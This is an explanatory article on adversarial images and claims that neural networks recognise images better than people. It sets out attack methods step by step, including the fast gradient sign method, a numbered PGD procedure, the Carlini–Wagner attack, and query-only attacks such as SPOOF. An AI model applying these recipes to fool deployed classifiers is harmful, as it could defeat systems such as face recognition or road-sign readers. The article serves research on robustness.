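# Adversarial images and the claim of superhuman image recognition

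## Image classifiers, benchmarks and adversarial images

An image classifier is a computer program that names what a digital picture shows. Since about 2012 the best classifiers have been neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers that a training procedure sets from labelled examples. People often claim that these networks now recognise images better than humans do. Researchers tend to be more careful. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, wrote of "near-human accuracy", and Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, wrote that networks match people on several tasks. A discovery from 2013 challenges even these more careful statements. Someone with access to a network can change a photograph too slightly for a person to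 notice and turn a correct answer into a confident wrong one. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took this to suggest that classifiers do not learn the concepts behind their labels, and compared them to a Potemkin village, a façade that works on naturally occurring pictures but fails on others. Defenders of the claim that networks outperform humans answer that nobody builds a classifier to label pictures made to defeat it.

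### From pixels to a label

A digital picture is a list of numbers. A greyscale image has one number per pixel, for brightness, and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. Programmers usually rescale the brightness to run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The handwritten digits in MNIST, a small dataset that researchers use for quick experiments, measure 28 by 28 pixels, so each is a list of 784 numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. Image files commonly store each number in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels. The step between levels is 1/255 of the full range, and researchers use it as their unit for small changes.

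The network takes the list, usually written x, and passes it through layers of multiplication, addition and simple nonlinear functions. It produces one score, or logit, for each label it can give. A final step, the softmax, raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, giving shares between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. With three possible labels and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The predicted label, f(x), is the one with the largest share. Researchers treat these shares as probabilities and call the largest one the network's confidence, but the calculation doesn't guarantee that a network with a confidence of 0.99 is right 99 times in 100.

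Training uses a loss, which measures how wrong an output is. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the correct label. In the example above, the loss is 0.41 if the first label is correct and 2.41 if the third is.

The gradient of the loss is another list, which gives, for each adjustable number, the rate at which the loss rises as that number rises. During training, the picture stays fixed and the adjustable numbers are the network's internal weights. The training procedure nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, then moves on to the next pictures. But the loss depends on the picture as well as the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues write it J(θ, x, y), where θ is the weights, x is the picture and y is the correct label. Backpropagation, the standard training algorithm, can compute the gradient with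 respect to x with just as little computation. With the weights fixed, an attacker can use this gradient to find which pixels to brighten and which to darken to make the network's answer worse.

### ImageNet and its error rates

The best-known test of image classifiers comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that Jia Deng and colleagues introduced in 2009. By August 2014 it held about 14 million images, sorted under nearly 22,000 concepts from WordNet, a hierarchy of English word meanings. An annual contest began in 2010 with a fixed subset of 1,000 classes, and most people who cite "ImageNet accuracy" mean accuracy on that subset. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers picked the classes so that none contains another, and from 2012 they included 120 breeds of dog. The contest supplied about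 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images for checking progress and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers withheld.

How the images were labelled matters for any comparison with people. The organisers typed each class name into several image search engines, in several languages, and showed the results to paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers read a definition of the class and marked the pictures that contained such an object. Hard classes such as Burmese cats needed more votes than easy ones such as cats. The workers therefore answered a yes-or-no question about one class at a time, while a network (or a person who sits the same test) has to find the right name among a thousand. The labels are still accurate, as Russakovsky and colleagues found only 5 mistakes when they checked 1,500 test images by hand.

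Each image has only one label, because labelling every object in more than a million photographs would have cost too much. But a picture labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and a program that answers "apple" has made no real mistake. The contest therefore let programs give up to five labels per image and counted the answer as correct if any of them matched. Top-5 error is the share of test images on which all five guesses are wrong, and top-1 error is the share on which the most confident guess is wrong. The top-5 rule lets a program list both "apple" and "strawberry", but it also accepts an answer that ranks the wrong breed of terrier first and the right one fourth. Both measures ranked the contestants in the same order, and from 2012 the organisers used top-5 alone. The choice of measure matters more when comparing programs with people, because the two error rates for one network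 can differ widely.

Both rates are averages over a fixed set of photographs. They don't measure performance on pictures that differ very slightly from those photographs, which is where problems were found.

### The definition of an adversarial image

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name. They wrote the altered picture as x + r, where x is the original and r, the perturbation, is a list of changes with one entry for every number in x. Their procedure looked for the smallest r that would produce a chosen wrong label, with every pixel kept between 0 and 1. Much later work fixes a budget ε in advance and asks whether any r within the budget will do. In that form, for a picture x that the network labels correctly as y, the altered picture x + r is adversarial if

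‖r‖ ≤ ε and f(x + r) ≠ y, while the true label of x + r is still y.

A computer can check the size of r and the network's answer, but not the true label. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, writes the true-label condition using an "oracle", a function that always returns the right answer, but experimenters have no such function. They take the label that people gave the clean photograph and assume that a small change to the image doesn't alter it. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) states this assumption explicitly. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) reports a test of it, in which 349 people on Mechanical Turk looked at original and altered MNIST digits and could still read the overwhelming majority of the altered ones. This supports the assumption for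 digits, though the paper calls the experiments preliminary.

The definition does not require the change to be invisible. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* calls this supposed requirement a common misunderstanding. It argues that if the change had to be imperceptible, nobody could make an adversarial image that fools a human, because a change in a person's answer is a change in what the person perceives.

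The size of a perturbation depends on how it is measured. The L∞ size is the largest change to any single number in the list. The L2 size is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A third measure, L0, counts the pixels that changed. Suppose an attacker shifts all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.1. The L∞ size is 0.1 and the L2 size is 2.8. If the attacker instead flips one pixel from black to white, both sizes are 1. Flipping one pixel is therefore ten times as large a change as shifting them all when measured by L∞, but only a little over a third as large when measured by L2.

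Goodfellow and colleagues preferred L∞ because an 8-bit file discards any difference finer than 1/255, so a classifier should ignore a perturbation that moves no pixel by more than the file would have rounded off. In their ImageNet demonstration, ε was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after the network converts the pixel values. Carlini and Wagner likewise made Inception v3, an ImageNet network, misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. The description "a change people cannot see" is accurate at that scale.

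*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports trials in which people did poorly at picking out images with small adversarial perturbations, but spotted the tampering more than half the time from ε = 4/255 upwards and more than 80% of the time at 8/255. A viewer who notices the tampering can still recognize what the picture shows.

No measure of this kind matches human vision closely. Borji points out that a slight rotation, which people barely notice, greatly changes many pixel values, while removing a few important edges can ruin a picture with only a small change in L2 or L∞ distance. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge this but use the standard measures, as most researchers do. It seems best to treat ε as a limit that makes experiments comparable, and only as a rough indication of what people see.

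### What the attacker wants and knows

A budget is one part of a threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes as a set of assumptions about an adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The paper argues that without a stated threat model, a claim to have secured a network is either impossible to refute or trivially false. With no limit on the changes, for example, an attacker could replace the cat with a photograph of a dog.

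A targeted attack aims for a specific wrong label, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. The difference can be large on ImageNet, where an untargeted attack may succeed by getting one breed of terrier labelled as another. Targeted attacks give stranger results. Szegedy and colleagues published a set of altered photographs that AlexNet, winner of the 2012 contest, labelled as ostriches in every case.

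A white-box attacker has the whole network, including its weights, and can compute the gradient with respect to the pixels. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the outputs, which sometimes include probabilities and sometimes only the label. Black-box attacks are slower but still feasible. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, and an attacker may also build images against a substitute network and rely on them to fool the real one. NIST acknowledges that white-box access is a very strong assumption but justifies it as a way to test the worst case. Anyone who cites a white-box result against a deployed system must therefore also argue that an attacker could get such access or succeed without it.

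### Four kinds of picture

People who argue about machine vision tend to treat four kinds of picture as one. A perturbed photograph is an ordinary picture plus a small perturbation r, and the definition above was written for this case. A fooling image shows no object that people can make out, but a network labels it as one, such as "centipede". The patterns resembling television static in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) are examples. A picture of an altered physical object has the perturbation in the scene itself, as with the printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition and the black and white stickers on road signs that NIST describes. An unaltered photograph may also be hard to classify, for instance because it shows a familiar thing in an odd place, such as Borji's example of an elephant in a living room.

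The formal definition does not cover static, because static has no true label for the attack to preserve. The elephant picture was made without optimisation, so it is not an adversarial image. Misclassifying it is an ordinary error, which would show up in benchmark accuracy if the benchmark contained enough pictures like it.

### When people hesitate too

Bartoldson and colleagues found a case where the condition about the true label fails, though it seems safe when the changes are tiny. They used CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small colour pictures in ten classes such as horse, deer and truck, and trained a network on adversarial images to make it resistant to them. In 2024 it was the most resistant network on that benchmark. When they ran AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, on the 10,000 test images with an L∞ budget of 8/255, the network misclassified 2,629 of them.

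Three members of the research team and GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that also accepts images, labelled those 2,629 altered pictures. The three people then labelled the clean versions. Average accuracy was 25% lower on the altered pictures. The team counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one human did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 pictures were invalid. Some no longer showed a clear object. In 39% of the invalid ones, the picture had come to look like something else, and the network and most of the human raters gave the same wrong answer.

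Suppose an attack alters a photograph of a horse so that it looks like a deer, and both the network and people answer "deer". The benchmark keeps the label that people gave the clean photograph, so it records an error. By that label, the image is adversarial and has fooled the people as well as the network. If the true label is instead whatever the altered picture shows, the network has classified it correctly and the attack has fooled nobody. Leaving out the 727 invalid pictures raises the network's adversarial accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

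The team also estimated that people would score about 90% on the full set of altered images. That estimate is uncertain because it assumes people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the network got right, which nobody showed them. It also relies on only three raters, all of whom worked on the project. The choice of network is a more important limit, because earlier work cited by Bartoldson and colleagues found that images made against a hardened network mislead people more easily than images made against an ordinary one. Ordinary networks fail under changes as small as the last bit of each pixel, and no viewer hesitates over the label of an image changed that little. A critic of the superhuman claim can therefore rely on those images and leave out the disputed ones. With hardened networks and pixel changes of up to about 8/255, someone has to look at the images before counting every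 changed answer as a mistake.

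## How images that fool a network are made

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and an attacker has to pick a new value for each one. Random values work badly. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to MNIST digits that people could hardly read them, and a network still labelled 51% correctly. When they computed the changes for a particular network, that network's accuracy fell to zero, even though the changes were only about one-sixteenth as large as the random noise.

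Most methods for computing the changes use the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. They differ in how far they follow the gradient and whether they look for the smallest change that works or the most damaging change within a set size limit. An attacker who cannot compute the gradient has to use one from another network or search for a change by repeatedly querying the target network.

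### The smallest change that gives a chosen label

With l for the chosen wrong label, the problem that Szegedy and colleagues set themselves is

minimise ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l and every entry of x + r lying between 0 and 1.

The limits of 0 and 1 keep the result a valid picture. The condition on the label is the awkward part. As r grows, the label stays the same until it suddenly flips, so it gives no hint about which direction to try. The loss does change smoothly, so they put it in place of the condition:

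minimise c·|r| + loss(x + r, l), with every entry of x + r between 0 and 1.

The loss here is measured against the wrong label, l, so lowering it makes that label more probable. The constant c sets how heavily changes to the picture are penalised. If c is large, the picture barely changes and the label may not flip, while if c is small, the label flips but the picture changes more than it had to. For each value of c, a standard optimisation algorithm, L-BFGS, finds a solution, and an outer search over c looks for the closest picture that the network labels l. The result is approximate because a network's loss has many separate low points and L-BFGS may stop at one that isn't the lowest, so a smaller perturbation may exist.

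This procedure succeeded on every picture and every network that Szegedy and colleagues tried. For AlexNet the average change, as a root mean square over the pixels, was 0.0065, or less than two brightness levels. The MNIST classifiers needed changes of roughly 0.06 to 0.14, at least about ten times as large. The procedure was slow because each picture needed a full optimisation for each of several values of c.

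### One step along the gradient

Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the search with a single calculation, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

∇ₓ J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and "sign" keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative. Suppose the gradient for three pixels is 0.3, −0.002 and 1.5. The method brightens the first and third by ε and darkens the second by ε. The second pixel hardly affects the loss but changes as much as the others, because an L∞ constraint limits each pixel separately, and changing one pixel less would not allow a larger change to another.

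The paper's best-known illustration, the ImageNet demonstration with ε = 0.007, starts with a photograph of a panda. The network GoogLeNet labels the altered version a gibbon, though the two pictures look identical on the page.

The paper's error rates come from smaller datasets and larger pixel changes. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a maxout network (whose units each output the largest of several linear functions) misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A simpler classifier with no hidden layers misclassified 99.9%. A shift of 0.25 is about 64 brightness levels, which is easily visible. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by arguing that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or no ink, and that people can read the altered digits without difficulty. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.1, the error rate was 87.15%, but the researchers had already rescaled the pixel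 values, so this ε isn't directly comparable with others.

### Why tiny changes add up

A classifier simple enough to work out by hand shows how a change of one brightness level per pixel can matter. It multiplies each of the 150,528 inputs by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. A positive score means "cat" and a negative score means "not cat". The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), which is the softmax for two labels, turns the score into the probability of "cat". Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and a photograph of a cat scores +2, which gives "cat" a probability of 0.88.

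The attacker now moves every input by 1/255 against the sign of its weight. Each move lowers the score by 0.01/255, or about 0.00004. There are 150,528 of them and they all push the same way:

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.90.

The score falls from +2 to −3.90, and the probability of "cat" falls from 0.88 to 0.02. If the attacker had chosen the direction of each move by tossing a coin, most of the moves would have cancelled out. The typical total would then depend on the square root of the number of inputs:

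√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015.

The score would stay within a few hundredths of +2. Both perturbations have the same L∞ and L2 sizes, but the computed one has about 388 times the effect.

Goodfellow and colleagues gave the general form of this calculation. With n inputs, an average weight size of m and a limit of ε on the change to each input, the worst-case shift is εmn, so it grows in proportion to the number of inputs. In an image the size of an MNIST digit, with 784 inputs and the same weights, a change of 1/255 per pixel could shift the score by only 0.03. That fits with the much larger changes that attacks on MNIST need.

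In real networks, the weights differ in size, the layers are not all linear, and a pixel that is already black cannot get darker. But for a linear classifier, the fast gradient sign method finds the worst perturbation exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on one that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, and the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. They argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen, though there are several competing explanations.

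### Projected gradient descent

The fast gradient sign method assumes that the gradient at the original picture stays a good guide all the way to the edge of the budget. In a deep network the gradient changes along the way, so a single large step can overshoot or head in a poor direction. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

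xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y))),

where L is the loss, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which brings the picture back inside the budget. In practice an attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Fix the budget ε, a smaller step size α and a number of steps.
2. Start from a random point inside the budget, by adding to each pixel value a random amount between −ε and +ε.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current picture.
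4. Move every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
5. Reset any value that has moved more than ε from its original to the nearest allowed value, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the chosen number of steps is complete.
7. If the network still gives the right label, go back to step 2 and try another random start.

For example, a pixel with an original brightness of 100 on the 0 to 255 scale and a budget of 8 levels may end anywhere from 92 to 108. If it has reached 107 and the gradient points upwards, a step of 2 takes it to 109 and the projection returns it to 108. If the gradient later changes sign, the pixel can come back down, which the one-step method doesn't allow.

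The loss has many local peaks within the budget, so a search like this could easily get stuck. Mądry and colleagues checked how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several test pictures. The runs ended at peaks that were far apart but had nearly the same loss, with no extreme outliers. A photograph therefore has many different adversarial versions close to it, and one run usually does about as well as any other. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better than PGD, though they acknowledged that there might be isolated points with a much higher loss that such attacks don't find.

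PGD has lasted well. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as the standard benchmark attack for testing defences.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner went back to the original question of how small a change can be. Their version of the problem is

minimise ‖δ‖ + c · g(x + δ), with every entry of x + δ between 0 and 1,

where δ is the perturbation and g is a function that drops to zero or below exactly when the network gives the target label. (They call it f, a letter already taken here by the classifier.) They tried seven candidates for g. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, did worst, and the best candidates found changes about a third as large.

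One of the most effective choices of g uses the logits, the raw scores before the softmax. It is the largest logit among the other labels minus the logit of the target, or zero if the target is already ahead. With logits of 2, 1 and 0 and the third label as the target, g is 2, which is the gap the attacker has to close. Cross-entropy works poorly because it depends on the softmax probabilities, which change less steadily than the logits. When a network is confident, the probability of the target hardly responds to small changes near the original picture, then responds strongly near the point where the label flips. If c, the weight on g, is large enough to get the search moving, it is far too large later on, and the search moves sharply toward the target label without keeping the change small.

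Carlini and Wagner also kept pixels within range by writing each new pixel value as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searching over w. Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the pixel stays between 0 and 1 and the optimiser needs no clipping. To choose c, they ran 20 rounds of binary search, with up to 10,000 optimisation steps in each. They then rounded every pixel to a whole brightness level. Rounding sometimes undid such small changes, so they adjusted single pixels to repair the damage.

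Carlini and Wagner made separate versions of their attack for the L2, L∞ and L0 measures of how much an image is changed. On ImageNet, the L0 version, which minimizes the number of changed pixels, had to change an average of 48 of the more than 89,000 pixels in an image to get any wrong label from Inception v3. Forcing a randomly chosen wrong label took an average of 410 pixels.

Their comparison of L∞ attacks on the same network shows what the extra steps gain. Each cell gives the share of 1,000 pictures on which the attack succeeded, with the average L∞ size of the successful changes in brackets. (One brightness level is 0.004.)

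| Attack | Any wrong label | Random wrong label | Least likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 100% (0.004) | 2% (0.064) | 0% |
| Iterated gradient sign | 100% (0.004) | 99% (0.01) | 98% (0.03) |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100% (0.004) | 100% (0.006) | 100% (0.01) |

The iterated method is close to PGD but has no random start. One step works as well as thousands when the attacker will accept any mistake, but it almost never produces a particular mistake, even though Carlini and Wagner let the allowed change to the image grow as large as necessary. Each attack took at most a few minutes per image.

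### What a failed attack shows

An attack can fail because the network is resistant or because the attack is weak. Defensive distillation looked very strong for a time because the attacks tried against it were weak. Its inventors trained one network, then trained a second on the first one's output probabilities, dividing the logits by a constant T both times. The defence cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% on undefended networks to 0.5%.

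Carlini and Wagner worked out why. With T = 100, training made the logits about a hundred times larger to compensate for the division. After training, the network no longer divides them, so the softmax gives one label a probability of almost exactly 1 and the rest almost exactly 0. The gradient becomes so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero, which stops attacks that follow the gradient. The adversarial images still existed, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses the logits directly, found them for 100% of the pictures, with changes only slightly larger than before.

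Adversarial accuracy is an upper estimate, and a better attack can only lower it. It also depends on how carefully the tester sets up the attack. With PGD, the tester has to choose the step size, the number of steps and the loss, and a poor choice makes a network look stronger than it is. The builder of a defence has little incentive to look for better settings.

AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, reduces this problem. Its four attacks have no parameters for the user to tune, so laboratories that use the same budget run the same test and can compare their scores. A picture counts towards adversarial accuracy only if the network labels it correctly under all four attacks. A defence that blocks one attack by accident, as distillation did through rounding, must still withstand the other three. A network that withstands all four may still be fooled by a different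 attack.

### Attacks without access to the network

Every method described so far needs the network's weights. An attacker without them can build a substitute by submitting pictures to the target system, recording its answers, and training another network to give the same answers. The attacker then uses any of the methods above to make adversarial images against the substitute and submits them to the target, which they may also fool.

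Szegedy and colleagues measured how often adversarial images made for one small MNIST network fool another. They split the training digits into two halves and trained networks on each. Adversarial digits made for a network trained on the first half fooled a network trained on the second half only 5.9% of the time, against 2.4% for random noise of the same size. When they enlarged the perturbations by roughly 60%, the rate rose to 43%, while random noise of that size caused errors only 2.7% of the time. The enlarged perturbations worked 98% of the time against a network trained on the same half but with a different number of units. Networks trained on different halves therefore shared weaknesses, but an attacker who relied on this had to make larger changes than one with direct access to the target network.

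Pushing the image further past the point where the label flips can also improve transfer. In the Carlini–Wagner attack, the optimiser continues until the target's logit leads all the others by at least κ, a margin the attacker sets. Carlini and Wagner made such high-confidence images on an ordinary network and used them to fool a distilled one.

Query attacks don't need a substitute network. If the target returns probabilities, the attacker can make a small change to the image and keep it if the probability of the correct label drops. Testing the image's 150,528 numbers one at a time would take 150,528 queries per gradient estimate, so practical methods change many pixels at once along random directions. If the target returns only a label, most small changes don't alter the output. The attacker can instead start with a picture that already gets a wrong label and move it towards the original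 photograph, keeping only moves that leave the label wrong. The picture ends up close to the original, just on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

### Evolving fooling images

An attacker can also build a picture from scratch using only queries to the network. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, did this with an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps the ones that score well. Their program stored the highest-scoring picture found so far for each label. In each round, it randomly altered one of these pictures and showed the result to the network. If the network gave the new picture a higher probability for any label than the picture stored for that label, the new one replaced it. Altering a low-scoring "lizard" could therefore produce the best "bagel" so far.

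The images were encoded in two ways. In the direct encoding, every pixel had its own numbers, which began as random noise and changed independently. In the indirect encoding, a small network took a pixel's coordinates and returned its colour. Such networks use functions like sines and bell curves, so they tend to produce stripes, repeated shapes and symmetrical patterns.

On MNIST, both encodings soon produced pictures that looked nothing like digits but were labelled as digits by the network with 99.99% confidence. ImageNet was harder. After 20,000 generations of the direct encoding, the median confidence across the 1,000 labels was 21.59%, although for 45 labels the program found static that AlexNet classified with at least 99% confidence. The patterned pictures from the other encoding reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about the same as AlexNet's confidence on real photographs.

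Nguyen and colleagues had hoped, with some reason, for recognisable pictures. Visitors to a website called PicBreeder had used the same indirect encoding to breed pictures that people could name, and AlexNet often gave those a related label. But a program that selected only for the network's confidence rarely produced recognisable pictures. Its pictures usually had only the features that distinguish one label from others. The "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Many pictures repeated one element many times, and when the researchers removed some of the copies, the network's confidence often fell a little.

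About a fifth of the pictures evolved for GoogLeNet or AlexNet, which differ in design, got the same label from the other network (20.7% in one direction and 17.3% in the other). When the program scored pictures by the average confidence of three different networks, it still found pictures above 90% for 231 of the 1,000 labels. The researchers also showed that gradient ascent, which starts from a nearly blank picture and follows the pixel gradient towards a chosen label, gives mostly unrecognisable pictures with 99.99% confidence. Carlini and Wagner later started their attack from an all-black picture and obtained every MNIST digit label without drawing anything that a person would read as that digit. The black picture needed no changes for the label "1", because their network already gave it that label.

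### SPOOF and later classifiers

AlexNet dates from 2012, and its successors make far fewer errors on ImageNet. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) tested in *SPOOF* whether these successors are also harder to fool with meaningless pictures. They repeated the earlier experiments on AlexNet; ResNet-50, a deeper network from 2015; and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer from 2020 that divides a picture into patches and compares them with one another.

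They added a much simpler method of their own, SPOOF, which needs no gradient and no population of pictures. It starts from an all-black picture. The program chooses a pixel and one of its three colour values at random, sets that value to a random number and queries the network. It keeps the change if the probability of the target label has gone up and otherwise undoes it. It repeats this 50,000 times for each label.

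| Network | Median confidence | Mean confidence | Labels for which the attack succeeded | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 96.85% | 75.42% | 89.12% | 2.35% |
| ResNet-50 | 98.02% | 79.53% | 96.04% | 1.25% |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.61% | 99.41% | 100% | 3.62% |

The two older networks were hard to fool for many labels, as their lower means show, even though their medians make them look equally easy to fool. ViT-B/16 had almost no such labels and reached a median of 95% after about 13,700 queries. Both later networks are better classifiers than AlexNet, but neither was safer against SPOOF. They are not the newest classifiers, and three networks are too few to tell whether the transformer design made ViT-B/16 easier to fool.

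The repeat of the 2015 experiment also showed that random static with a confident label is easier to find than the earlier results suggested. The 2015 median confidence for static on ImageNet was 21.59%. Gupta and colleagues got a similar median of 25.89% on AlexNet with about 8,000 queries per label, but it rose to 99.91% with 50,000 queries. The earlier figure was low because of how long the program had run.

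One remedy is to give the network an extra label for fooling images and train it on examples of them. Nguyen and colleagues tried this for 15 rounds on MNIST, and evolution kept finding new pictures that the network classified with high confidence. On ImageNet, the median confidence for newly evolved patterns fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. Gupta and colleagues saw less benefit. After retraining, patterned pictures still reached a median of 83.97% on AlexNet, and SPOOF, with three times as many queries as before, got above 97% on all three networks. ResNet-50 with the extra label did resist random static, for which the median dropped from 79.51% to 2.60%. The weaker results may be partly because Gupta and colleagues retrained only the final layer, whereas Nguyen and colleagues trained a new network on the enlarged dataset.

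### Whether people notice the changes

Unlike fooling images, which nobody mistakes for ordinary photographs, altered photographs are supposed to pass as ordinary. Researchers have tested this with a large number of viewers for one family of attacks, called unrestricted attacks, which have no fixed limit on how much they can change the pixels. They may recolour a wall or redraw a background, on the theory that a viewer won't notice a change that looks natural. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) tested six of these attacks in *SCOOTER*. Three change colours, and three produce a new version of the picture using diffusion models, the type of program behind many AI image generators.

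The study recruited 346 people online, and each saw pictures from a single attack. They first had to pass a colour-vision test and pick out the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. Each then rated 50 real ImageNet photographs and 50 altered ones, in random order, from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Six further pictures served as attention checks. People rated each picture by itself and never saw the real and altered versions of a photograph side by side.

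Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test to find out whether real and altered pictures look the same. An ordinary significance test can't establish that, since a study may fail to find a difference only because it was too small. An attack would pass the equivalence test if the data showed that the average ratings of real and altered pictures differed by no more than 0.2 points.

| Attack | Type | Photographs on which it fooled the network | Average rating, altered | Average rating, real |
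|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | colour | 14.2% | −1.06 | +0.92 |
| cAdv | colour | 30.8% | −1.67 | +0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | colour | 92.2% | −1.69 | +1.03 |
| DiffAttack | diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | +1.00 |
| AdvPP | diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | +0.59 |
| ACA | diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | +0.72 |

All six attacks failed. The smallest gap, for AdvPP, was 1.1 points, more than five times the margin, so a lack of participants doesn't explain the result. The published descriptions of these attacks had presented the changes as imperceptible, often based on automatic measures of image quality. Those measures did badly here. Together they ranked Natural Color Fool first, but people found it the easiest to spot.

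Across six attacks, Fazlija and colleagues found no consistent relation between how often an attack fooled the network and how visible it was. The most successful attack was also the most obvious, though, and the least obvious one rarely worked. SemanticAdv, the simplest of the six, shifts the colours of the whole picture and was harder to notice than four of the others.

The choice of network probably made the changes more visible. The attacks had to fool a ResNet-50 adversarially trained to resist changes of up to 4/255 per pixel, and Fazlija and colleagues suggest that this forced the attacks to alter the pictures more than an ordinary network would have required. The participants also knew that they were looking for edits, and they gave even real photographs an average of only about +0.6 to +1.0. A person who glances at a picture for some other purpose might miss more. The study tested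 only unrestricted attacks, so its results don't carry over to images made with a small pixel budget, such as the panda.

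## What the claim of superhuman image recognition rests on

The claim that networks recognise images better than people comes mostly from the ImageNet contest. In 2014 its organisers measured how well a person could do on the contest's test, and early in 2015 a group of networks got a slightly lower error rate. Later studies with more people, better labels and new photographs concluded that networks caught up several years after that, and that the answer depends a good deal on which pictures are in the test.

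### The person who scored 5.1%

The organisers built a web page that showed one test image beside a list of all 1,000 class names. The list grouped similar classes together and showed 13 training photographs for each. The person could scroll or search the list, and chose up to five labels under the same top-5 rule as the programs.

Untrained people found this extremely hard, mainly because they didn't know which classes existed, so the organisers relied on two people, A1 and A2, who practised first. A1 practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 test images, while A2 practised on 100 and labelled 258. They averaged about one image a minute, though a picture of a dog, bird or monkey could take several minutes.

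In the original test, a person did better than the best network. The person, A1, got 5.1% of the images wrong, while GoogLeNet, the network that had won the 2014 contest, got 6.8% of the same images wrong. The organisers calculated a one-sided p-value of 0.022 for this difference, which means that two equally accurate labellers would produce a lead of about 1.7 points or more for the person about 2% of the time. Both were right on 1,352 images and both were wrong on 30. Of the other 118 images, only the person was right on about 72 and only the network was right on about 46.

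A2 did much worse, getting 12.0% of images wrong against GoogLeNet's 5.8% on the same images. In nearly half of these errors, A2 had not spotted the right class in the list. If A2 had been the only annotator, people could have announced superhuman recognition in 2014. The organisers also calculated the error rate if an image counted as correct whenever either person got it right. On the 204 images that both had labelled, it was 2.4%, compared with 4.9% for GoogLeNet. That rule is generous, because it allows the pair up to ten guesses between them, but the low rate shows that the two people mostly made different mistakes.

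The organisers went through the errors by hand and attributed 37% of A1's mistakes to fine-grained classes such as dog breeds, compared with 7% of GoogLeNet's. Another 24% of A1's mistakes, 18 images, happened because A1 had not thought of the class. Without those 18, the human error rate would have been 3.9%. Of GoogLeNet's errors, 21% were due to very small or thin objects, 13% to colour or contrast filters on the photographs, and 6% to statues, sketches and plush toys. A1 never missed an object because it was small or thin. Much of the human error rate seems to reflect unfamiliarity with dog breeds and the class list, both of which a network learns from 1.2 million training images.

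### The 4.94% result of 2015

In February 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft reported a top-5 error of 4.94% on the ImageNet challenge in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015). The contest's server scored their answers on all 100,000 test images. As far as they knew, this was the first published case of a program beating people on the challenge. They got this result by combining the outputs of six networks. Their best single network had an error of 5.71% on the validation images, worse than that of the human annotator A1.

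The human figure comes from only 1,500 images, and a different 1,500 would have given a somewhat different rate. The standard error of a proportion measures how much:

√(0.051 × 0.949 / 1,500) ≈ 0.0057, or 0.57 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so A1's error rate on the full test set was probably between 4.0% and 6.2%. The networks' rate is much more certain, with a standard error of 0.07 points, because it comes from 100,000 images. The gap between 5.1% and 4.94% is 0.16 points, which is less than a third of A1's standard error and equals two or three images in A1's sample. A gap that small is not, by itself, evidence of who was better.

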